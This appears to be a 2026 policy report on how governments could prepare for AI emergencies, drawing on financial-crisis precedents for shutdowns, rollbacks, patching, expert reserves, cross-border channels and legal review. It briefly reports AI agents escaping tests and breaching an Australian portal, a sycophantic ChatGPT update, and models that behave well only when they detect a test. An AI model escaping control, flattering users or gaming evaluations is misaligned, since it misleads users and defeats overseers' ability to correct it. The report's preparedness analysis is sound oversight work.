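*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar plan for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous AI model. Writing the plan would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. A useful plan would also list where copies of the model run, who can stop each one, which hospitals and other essential services rely on it, and what they would use instead. Insurance that paid those customers during a shutdown could partly serve the purpose of loss-absorbing debt, because officials would have less reason to fear ordering one.

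Governments probably can't rely on companies' promises for these plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited the difficulty of acting alone.

### What takes the place of money

A central bank can create any amount of money immediately, and the same money helps almost any bank. A loan is also fairly easy to undo, since the bank can repay it. Mehta points out that AI has no such backstop, because no institution can supply something that stops the damage everywhere if a misaligned system spreads.

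The nearest equivalent depends on who needs help. A hospital whose AI model goes offline needs another model or enough staff to work without one. A company under attack needs a working patch and people to install it. If an AI agent has escaped, officials need someone who controls the computers it is using. Each of these takes preparation, much like pledging collateral. For example, a hospital can't safely switch to a rival developer's model during an emergency if nobody has checked how that model handles patient records.

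The table compares the main tools. The times are rough estimates for cases where officials already have the legal authority and know which system to act on.

| Tool | Who carries it out | Time to take effect | Reversible? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit who can use a model, or what it can do | Developer | Minutes to hours | Yes | Attackers can switch to another model |
| Return to an earlier model | Developer, then customers | About a day | Yes | The earlier model may have the same fault |
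| Shut down a model on company computers | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes to days | Mostly, though customers' losses remain | Harms everyone who relies on it |
| Patch software | Software maker, then each user | Hours to months | Usually | Many users install patches late |
| Replace cryptography | Everyone who uses it | Months or years | Slowly | Attackers may find the weakness first |
| Withdraw published model weights | Nobody can do it fully | – | – | Existing copies keep working |

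Developers can limit a model quickly but may take much longer to restore it. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and took about six months to start bringing the feature back. Gemini's other functions kept working in the meantime. A partial limit like this does less harm than a shutdown, so developers should build their systems to allow many of them.

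In April 2025, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to an earlier model after an update made it flatter users excessively. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions overnight as a stopgap, and the full rollback then took about a day. A rollback helps in an emergency only if the developer has kept the old model ready to run, customers' software still works with it, and it lacks the dangerous ability found in the newer model.

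Officials should also ask engineers to copy the agent's logs and working memory before shutting anything down, if copying takes only minutes. A shutdown may destroy the evidence of what the agent did.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model on their own computers. The copy needs no connection to the developer, so the developer can't shut it down remotely, and nobody has a complete list of who holds copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had leaked them online. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies continued to circulate.

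Officials can still make a published model harder to use. Hosting sites can remove the file, cloud companies can refuse to run it, and employers can ban it. These steps may deter casual users but won't stop a determined attacker with suitable computers. Any decision to stop a dangerous model therefore has to come before publication. Afterwards, most of the effort should go into protecting whatever the model could attack.

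### Patching through Gold Eagle

The main American programme for that protection is Gold Eagle, which launched on 14 July 2026 as a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with infrastructure companies and open-source software groups. Its tasks under June's executive order include avoiding duplicate searches for flaws, confirming that reported flaws are real, and setting priorities for repairing them and distributing patches (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*). According to the White House (2026), the programme had already begun receiving and ranking flaws when it launched.

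SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mostly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. Companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would handle daily operations or how the programme would protect sensitive data. Data protection is urgent because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

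*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Suppose AI tools find 1,000 flaws in a week, 50 of them dangerous, and engineers can repair only 200. If they repair flaws in random order, they will fix about 10 of the dangerous ones. With a correct ranking, they can fix all 50 and another 150 flaws.

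Ranking does not shorten the last stage, when each hospital or water company has to install the patch. A small organisation may have no one on duty to do it at the weekend. A patch clearinghouse also cannot speed up repairs much when the weakness is in the mathematics, as with December's cryptographic findings. Data on how quickly users have installed Gold Eagle's past patches would help an emergency committee estimate realistically how long a decision takes to have an effect.

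### Choosing what to prepare

Governments cannot prepare every tool for every kind of incident, so they usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Influenza headed Britain's list of pandemic risks from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's plans did not anticipate people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is even harder to forecast, and suggests looking for abilities that would help a government in many possible futures.

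The method has three stages. The first is to build a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI capability, and whether a human approves the crucial action. The three features give eight combinations per class, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each. This guards against a narrow set like the one behind an earlier American preparedness list, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

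In the second stage, raters judge government capabilities against each scenario. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. In the third stage, a government uses a decision rule to choose among the capabilities. A cautious government might choose those that help in the most scenarios without causing severe side effects, while another might count only those that change the outcome.

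So far, Mengesha and colleagues have rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the one that counted only decisive actions. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%, the highest share. Coordination seems useful in almost every scenario but rarely stops a crisis on its own, so a government also needs to be able to contain deployed models.

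The raters also thought that governments would usually have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The share of ratings describing something officials would need but could not improvise was highest for loss of control, at 62%. It was 36% for cyberattacks, partly because governments already have institutions for dealing with them.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one missing capability could make the whole response fail. If each of 12 capabilities had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is 54%.

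That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers count a capability as necessary if another necessary measure depends on it, which raises the total, and a partly successful response can still save lives. Their ratings are also informed guesses about events that have mostly not happened. But they recommend starting by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking whether officials already have working contacts at the developers and suppliers they would need. This first step is cheap and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

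### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Banks must hold more capital when they take more risk. Mehta applies this idea to AI models that developers use internally, before or instead of releasing them. This focus is sensible because the models that escaped from OpenAI's tests had not reached the public.

His proposal has two layers. The first is a reporting system. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and failures of a model's safety training to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank each report and pass it to a specialist group with a prepared response plan. Separate groups would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. The coordinator would also watch for patterns across companies, such as the same trick defeating safeguards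 at two of them.

The second layer uses three measures to decide how strictly a developer must restrict an internal model. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level yet seen in the industry. Mehta's hypothetical model took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying these gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed too little for the regulator to determine autonomy and reach precisely, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose more.

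The second measure, cumulative red-team hours, is the total time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more when the testers are independent or have deeper access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
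| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The third measure, the alignment robustness score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The example model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, and also falls short of the 1,000 weighted hours its tier requires. The developer would therefore have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, and pay for independent tests before expanding its use.

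All of the thresholds are illustrative, and the measures have weaknesses. Because the score is multiplied by reach, a model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero, but the models involved in July's break-in were in such an environment until they escaped. Mehta would set a minimum reach for highly capable models and recalculate whenever reach changes, but a model could escape before its score is recalculated. Autonomy is scored against the industry's leading model, so a model's score drops when a rival builds a more autonomous one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before.

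Companies could also game the figures, which Mehta calls the most structurally important failure. In his example, the developer could reach 1,000 weighted hours without further outside testing by adding about 1,375 hours of testing by its own team. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could score highly on robustness. Banks have gamed their risk estimates, and regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own model could reduce its capital requirement. Mehta proposes similar standard tables, along with outside audits and penalties for misreporting.

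He also warns that the government coordinator could itself become a danger, for example by using safety reports to conduct surveillance or punish companies that fall out of favour. His safeguards include legal limits on how officials use the data and a requirement that legislators periodically renew the system. The metrics are not ready to trigger orders, but a government could start collecting them in routine reports to see whether they predict incidents.

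### China's emergency system

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In February 2025, the new national emergency plan listed AI security risks among the dangers to monitor and prevent. In September, the standards committee TC260 published an emergency guide for companies that provide generative AI services.

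The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends automatic monitoring of what users enter and what models produce. For recovery, it recommends that companies assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and security, and cover catastrophic risks less. To strengthen the first two phases, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit beforehand to safeguards at set thresholds. For the response phase, they suggest keeping vetted outside experts ready to help.

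Chinese regulators used part of this system in early 2026, after OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had spread through the country's companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators could tell organisations under state control to stop using the software, though they could not recall it from everyone who had downloaded it. A democracy could do the same for its own agencies, but would need separate legal authority over private companies.

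### Finding experts in time

Most people who could diagnose a failing AI model work outside government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) finds that even the faster routes for hiring outside experts into American agencies routinely take three to six months.

| Route | Who can come | Likely time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities and nonprofits | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies; lender can end the loan at any time |
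| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone suitable, including company staff | Potentially short, but internal reviews cause delays | Cannot do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A, for a critical hiring need | Anyone suitable, including company staff | Perhaps days or a couple of weeks | 30 days, renewable once |
| Order under an existing contract | Contractor's staff | Weeks, up to two months | Contractors cannot take government decisions |

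Getting a security clearance can take longer than the hiring itself. Clearance at the Secret level usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, but 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022 went to people from other countries. Officials should therefore plan to put as many facts as possible in an unclassified briefing, so that they can also consult people without clearances.

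None of the routes in the table is fast enough for an emergency in which officials may have one night to decide. Agencies would have to complete hiring and clearance beforehand, then leave people in their normal jobs until an incident occurs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends a national AI reserve corps for this purpose, with regular joint training. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) similarly proposes a part-time reserve and a special hiring authority. Mahmood attributes the shortage of AI staff to pay caps, slow hiring and rules that force people to sell their investments.

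Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer and may own shares in it. The government can appoint them as special government employees for up to 130 days a year, which lets them keep their outside salary. But criminal law generally bars them from taking part in a decision that would directly affect their finances or their employer's. For example, an Anthropic engineer could not normally advise the government on whether to shut down an Anthropic model.

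Agencies can sometimes waive the rule, but a waiver would be a mistake for the shutdown decision. It would be better for the developer's engineers to answer questions as representatives of their company, and for people with no stake in the company to advise the committee. An engineer from a rival is not an ideal adviser, because the rival might gain customers from a shutdown. Contractors need the same checks, since the rules for federal employees generally don't apply to them.

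The reserve therefore has to be much larger than the team it supplies. Suppose a committee needs 12 experts to cover three shifts, can reach only half the reserve that night, and has to exclude a third of those it reaches because of their ties to the company. It would need a reserve of 36 people. Employers may also refuse to release staff in a crisis, when they need them most. Britain has an advantage because its AI Security Institute already has specialists on staff.

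### Exercises that lead to repairs

Britain's financial authorities rehearsed a banking crisis in 2004, three years before the run on Northern Rock. The National Audit Office's 2009 report found that they had learned from the exercise that their arrangements for a failing bank needed strengthening. But the Treasury gave other work priority, and nobody had a deadline for making the changes. Parliament passed a temporary law for taking over banks only in February 2008, five months after the run.

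CISA led the first US government exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024, and held a second that September. The results informed a January 2025 guide on how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily. The guide deals mainly with cybersecurity, so it is less useful for deciding who should stop an escaped agent. An exercise could test the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users, which NIST's May workshop did not settle. The organisers could give all three the same alarm and see whether each assumes that another will act.

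Discussion exercises cost little money, but participants can say that a system works without proving it. Committees should therefore also run live tests, starting small because the tests cause some disruption. A duty officer could telephone every member at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning, and record who answers. A developer could move 1% of its customers to an earlier model for an hour, and a hospital could work through a quiet shift without its AI tools. These tests would reveal the kind of failure that Silicon Valley Bank discovered during its run.

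Ministers and agency heads should attend at least one exercise a year, because sending deputies won't prepare them for decisions that only they can take. The organisers should include complications, such as a developer that gives the wrong time of onset or a senior decision-maker who can't be reached. They can then measure how long officials took to rank the first report and how many organisations applied the remedy. Each serious fault needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and a repeat test. If the deadline is missed, the committee's chair should have to explain the delay in writing to the legislature, confidentially if publishing the weakness would help an attacker.

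## Acting with other governments

A committee with trained staff and tested tools can still fail because it needs approval from another country. This happened to American officials on Sunday 14 September 2008, when their plan to sell Lehman Brothers to Barclays needed a British regulator's approval.

### The guarantee Barclays could not give

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades, as JPMorgan had done when it bought Bear Stearns in March. But Barclays had no time to hold the shareholder vote that British rules required. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, gives the fullest account of the weekend.

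The New York Fed's draft plan, dated Wednesday 10 September, listed approval by foreign regulators as an open issue, but staff did not plan to contact them until Friday evening, when the bankers would already be meeting. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, did speak to Callum McCarthy, the chairman of Britain's FSA, on Thursday. According to the FSA, it learned from Barclays on Saturday evening that the Americans wanted a guarantee. By early Sunday evening the FSA and Barclays had agreed that neither the FSA nor Barclays' board could approve one. Meanwhile, Wall Street banks had agreed to provide at least $20 billion to help the sale.

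The two sides still disagree about who was at fault. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told Valukas that the British government did not want Barclays to buy Lehman. The FSA answered that it had to protect a bank that was central to the British payment system, and that nobody had ever waived the shareholder vote in such circumstances. They also disagree about when the New York Fed learned of the problem. Baxter said it was late on Sunday, while the FSA said McCarthy had warned Geithner on Saturday that a deal would raise "significant issues".

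The refusal looks reasonable from the British side. Baxter said the New York Fed had no authority to issue a guarantee, so the Americans were asking a British bank to take a risk that they could not take. Barclays still announced on 17 September that it would buy Lehman's investment banking and trading divisions, according to Euromoney's *Barclays*, a timeline of the deal, but by then Lehman was bankrupt. Officials could have discovered the shareholder rule much earlier if they had worked through a cross-border sale together.

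They also lacked a shared understanding of the company. The New York Fed did not know that Lehman's London arm got all its cash from the parent in New York, so it was surprised when the arm collapsed immediately. Baxter assumed that the Bank of England could fund the arm. The FSA had asked whether the Federal Reserve would lend to it, and the New York Fed had said no.

### Freezing Landsbanki

Three weeks later, British ministers took coercive action against Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that held more than £4 billion for about 300,000 British savers in online accounts called Icesave. Because Icesave was a branch and not a British subsidiary, Iceland was responsible for supervising it and for the first layer of deposit insurance. Iceland took control of Landsbanki on 7 October 2008 and promised full protection only for deposits held in Iceland.

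Alistair Darling, the British Chancellor, telephoned Iceland's finance minister that day. He came away believing that Iceland would not honour its obligations to British savers, though the Icelandic government later said he had misunderstood. The next morning the Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Act required only that the Treasury reasonably believe someone abroad was likely to act to the detriment of the British economy, with no link to terrorism needed.

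The order took effect within hours and kept the assets in Britain, as ministers wanted. But the Treasury's list of sanctions targets now included Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda, and foreign banks became wary of making any payments to Iceland. On the same day, Britain put the local subsidiary of another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, into administration, and the parent failed a day later. Icelandic ministers blamed Britain, though Kaupthing might well have failed anyway, since Iceland's banks had grown to roughly ten times the size of its economy.

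Before acting on a phone call like Darling's, a committee could send the other government a two-sentence written summary of what it understood and ask for corrections within the hour. It should also check how using a particular legal power will look abroad. An AI order issued under counter-terrorism or sanctions law could frighten a foreign developer's customers and partners far more than the facts justified.

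### Dollars for foreign central banks

Central banks worked together much better in the same weeks. Many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods and could not renew those loans after Lehman failed. Their own central banks could create euros or pounds but not dollars. In a swap line, the Federal Reserve sends dollars to, say, the European Central Bank, which pays interest on the dollars and sends back euros of equal value. They reverse the exchange on a fixed date at the same exchange rate. The European Central Bank lends the dollars to banks in its own area and bears the loss if one of them fails.

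The Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007. On 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman's bankruptcy, it raised their combined limit from $67 billion to $247 billion and added lines for Japan, Britain and Canada. In October it removed the limits for its largest partners. Foreign central banks owed it more than $580 billion at the peak that December, and later repaid everything. Five of the lines have been permanent since 2013. On the Sunday of the Credit Suisse takeover in 2023, the central banks agreed to offer dollars daily instead of weekly.

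The officials already traded with one another and had a contract they could enlarge. More importantly, the contract settled who would bear the losses, the question that had stopped Barclays. Helping also served the Federal Reserve's own interests, because desperate foreign banks would have sold American assets and pushed up American borrowing costs.

A network of trusted partners can respond quickly and still exclude the countries in most danger. In 2008, the Federal Reserve turned down Iceland's request for a swap line. Chatham House describes a similar pattern in the reforms that followed the financial crisis, in which poorer countries had little say over rules that affected them.

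### Crisis management groups

After 2008, governments tried to build the same familiarity around individual banks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, expects every globally important bank to have a crisis management group. The authority in the bank's home country leads the group, which includes supervisors, central banks and resolution authorities from the main countries where the bank operates. A cooperation agreement for each bank sets out who does what and how members share information and keep it confidential. The members then prepare a plan together for the bank's failure.

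The group for Credit Suisse met intensively from the summer of 2022. Its leader, the Swiss regulator FINMA, went through two valuations of the bank with foreign members and sent them English translations of unfinished German legal documents. This work cut the time needed to carry out the plan from 7–10 days to 5, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Members received near-final documents on Saturday morning, 18 March 2023. The foreign authorities said they were ready to support the plan the next day, but Switzerland improvised a takeover instead.

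The Board found three weaknesses that matter for AI:

- The main US securities regulator, the SEC, received an invitation only in November 2022. Joining took some time because its commissioners had to approve the terms of the existing agreement.
- The group was too narrow. After the Swiss bond write-down, authorities in Britain and Hong Kong, as well as the EU, had to reassure investors in similar bonds.
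- The home authority needs to brief countries whose markets open first well before it acts.

From this evidence, the Financial Stability Board concluded that the international framework was sound, because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. That conclusion may be generous, since the Board's members include the authorities that built the framework, and nobody has yet used such a plan on a bank of that size. The evidence that the group improved communication is stronger than the evidence that its plan would have worked. The episode also shows that a shared plan does not bind the government that has to carry it out.

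### Depending on access and warning

Most leading AI developers are American companies, but harm from their models can occur anywhere. OpenAI's agent breached a portal in Australia, whose government heard about it a month later. In an emergency, other governments' ability to respond will depend largely on whether they can examine the model and whether someone tells them in time.

Britain has better access to AI models than most governments. In October, its AI Security Institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan. Talks to keep that access included a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York, but Narayan announced no binding agreement to guarantee it.

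An American emergency order could interrupt this access by accident. One worded as broadly as June's export order to Anthropic would also exclude British government testers, just when their help might be most useful. The two governments could agree on an exemption now. If permanent, it would resemble a swap line, since an ally could use it in a crisis without asking again.

The United States also briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found. Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Specialists can rarely judge a mathematical result without seeing some of it, so Britain probably received more than a warning. That sharing depended on decades of intelligence cooperation, which most countries do not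 have with the United States.

A crisis management group for each leading developer would extend this to more governments. The United States would lead the groups for American companies, and Britain, the European Commission and a few other heavily affected governments would join. Each government would name a duty officer and sign the confidentiality terms in advance, so that none joined late, as the SEC did. Together they would list the foreign hospitals, banks and public services that rely on the developer's models. A shutdown ordered at 7 p.m. on a Sunday in Washington would reach Tokyo at 8 or 9 a.m. on Monday, as offices open, so the Japanese government would need notice before the order took effect.

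These groups would be weaker than the ones for banks. FINMA needed foreign authorities to recognise its orders, which gave those authorities some influence over the plan. An American committee could shut down a model in an American data centre without foreign help, and would need that help mainly if an agent had spread to computers abroad. Allies would therefore have to offer something useful in return for influence, such as Britain's testing expertise or prompt reports of damage in their own countries.

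### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China both build advanced AI, but they do not trust each other enough to share plans. They held a first dialogue on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Bessent left export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out probably made the proposal easier to agree on.

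Both governments published an agreement at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each has one sentence saying that the countries agreed to establish a channel for incidents, and a few words on the dialogue. The summary in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds nothing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

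Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent spoke of going further, with a direct channel for alerts and shared methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

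| Subject | In the September texts | In officials' remarks only |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one | Either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models |
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits, next in or by November | Sharing ways to test models before release |
| Which incidents count | Nothing | "Serious" ones |
| Who answers, and what happens next | Nothing | Nothing by 17 November |
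| Military decisions | Nothing on AI | Humans always involved |

An American committee should base its plans only on what is in the middle column. Even if a line works, the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The memorandum could give them some of that practice.

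### Agreements kept in a drawer

Chatham House recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements for a crisis and leave them unsigned until they are needed. Governments need to settle the core beforehand, including the main obligations, the technical language and the outline of enforcement. The other parts should be modular, so that officials can choose those that fit the emergency. Existing institutions should be ready to carry out the agreement. Crossing an agreed red line, such as AI assistance in designing a biological weapon, would activate particular protocols.

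It also recommends private channels between decision-makers, because large multilateral meetings are too slow for an emergency. It proposes joint rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes. International organisations could prepare some protocols without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

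Chatham House's main precedent is a 2016 amendment to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. American officials led the drafting years before other governments were ready to accept it. This shows that an early draft can shorten a negotiation, but not that countries can adopt one overnight. The swap lines are better evidence for an emergency because the central banks had already signed and used their contract and only had to change the amounts. This suggests going further than a draft. Governments could now sign a short AI protocol covering contacts, confidentiality and the first message, and keep the disputed obligations as an unsigned draft.

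### Warning a rival

The most serious objection to a channel with China is that it could reveal weaknesses that nobody has repaired. For example, if American officials describe a flaw in widely used software, Chinese intelligence could exploit it before American hospitals install the patch. China would have the same worry about telling the United States.

One reply is that a warning can leave out the technical method. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before test launches of their long-range missiles. Each notice gave the planned date, launch area and impact area, but not how the missile worked. The agreement also specified which launches required notice. The AI channel still lacks a comparable definition of what must be reported.

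Leaving out the method reduces the danger but does not remove it, because knowing that a weakness exists tells a rival that it is worth looking for. Let p₀ be the chance that the rival exploits the weakness if nobody warns it, p₁ the chance if somebody does, L the loss from an attack and B the benefit of the warning to the sender. Warning the rival is worthwhile if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Suppose the loss L is 100 and its chance without any warning, p₀, is 20%. A general warning raises that chance to 22%, naming the affected algorithm raises it to 35%, and sending the full method raises it to 90%. These options add 2, 15 and 70 to the expected loss. If their benefits are 5, 10 and 12, only the general warning is worth sending. Part of the benefit is avoiding a misunderstanding, since a rival that sees a sudden rush to replace military encryption might think an attack is coming.

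The figures are invented, but they show why the answer changes over time. Once most users have installed a repair, p₁ falls towards p₀ and officials can share far more. Publicity has a similar effect. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the cryptographic weaknesses without naming the algorithms, telling Beijing the same thing privately would have added almost no risk.

Escaped agents are an easier case because little of the information the receiving government needs would help anyone build a weapon. That government mostly needs to know which addresses the agent has contacted, what traces it leaves and whom to call. It may also be the only government that can order the infected computers offline. The two countries could therefore begin with control incidents that have crossed a border, and test the line monthly with a message that requires a reply within an hour.

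## Reviewing and limiting emergency powers afterwards

A committee that cuts off a widely used model on a Sunday night can't first ask the developer's customers, the courts or the legislature whether they agree. These groups judge the decision later, and their judgement affects what the committee can do next time. After the financial rescues of 2008, Congress took away one of the Treasury's tools within two weeks, and a lawsuit over a single loan continued in American courts until 2018.

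### The lawsuit over AIG

The government's 79.9% stake in AIG was a condition of the Federal Reserve's loan. No other section 13(3) loan has given the government a share of the borrower, according to the Federal Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017). All but one of AIG's directors thought the terms were better than bankruptcy. AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, and the government sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

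Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive, sued in 2011 for more than $20 billion. After a 37-day trial, a judge ruled in 2015 that section 13(3) did not allow the government to take equity, so the stake was an illegal exaction, meaning property taken without legal authority. But he awarded no money, because the shares would have been worth nothing without the loan.

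In May 2017 the appeal court threw out that ruling without deciding whether the stake was lawful. It held that the right to sue belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had already refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records. Nine and a half years after the loan, the courts had still not given a binding answer on whether officials could demand equity in return for an emergency loan.

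The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argued that the appeal court's rule barred shareholders from suing (WLF, 2017). The rule sensibly stops any one shareholder from reopening a deal that the company has accepted, but it would work badly for AI. A developer that wants government contracts may decide not to challenge a doubtful order, and hospitals that lost access to its model might have no right to challenge the order themselves. An AI emergency law should therefore state who can challenge an order, and include customers who suffer serious losses.

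### The Credit Suisse bonds

Credit Suisse bondholders have done better so far. About 3,000 of them brought some 360 cases against the order that wiped out CHF 16.5 billion of the bank's bonds in March 2023. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked the order in one of these cases. *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (Federal Administrative Court, 2025) gives two main reasons.

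The first concerned the contract, which allowed the bonds to be written down if a specified event showed that the bank was no longer viable. The court found that no such event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements that weekend and the state's help had given it cash, not capital. CHF 16.5 billion in bonds therefore depended on the same distinction between illiquidity and insolvency.

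The second concerned the legal basis for taking property on this scale, which had to be clear and formal. The court found the existing statutes too vague, and it found the sentence that the government had added to its emergency ordinance that Sunday unconstitutional in several respects. *Auch Not kennt Recht* (2025), a commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, welcomed the ruling as a check on 25 years of growing executive power.

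The bondholders have not got their money back. The court has not decided whether to reverse the write-down, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA (2025), announced that it would appeal. The other cases are on hold until the Federal Supreme Court rules, and it had not ruled by 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

The Supreme Court has sided with the government in related cases. In October 2025 it dismissed a claim from a man whose 12,000 Credit Suisse shares had become 533 UBS shares (Bundesgericht's *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). In its written reasons for that decision, published in September 2026, the court accepted that the conditions for emergency law had existed (Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht*, 2026). In October 2026 it overturned a lower court's ruling and upheld the cancellation of senior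 managers' bonuses (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

These decisions make a win for FINMA more plausible but not certain, because a real emergency can justify quick action without justifying every measure in the package. A judge could likewise accept that an escaped AI agent was dangerous and still find that officials had no right to delete the developer's model.

### What legislatures took away

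During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury used its currency reserve, the Exchange Stabilization Fund, to back a guarantee of money-market funds without asking Congress. Congress did not wait for the courts to respond, and barred the Treasury from using the reserve for another such guarantee in the law of 3 October 2008 that funded the financial rescue.

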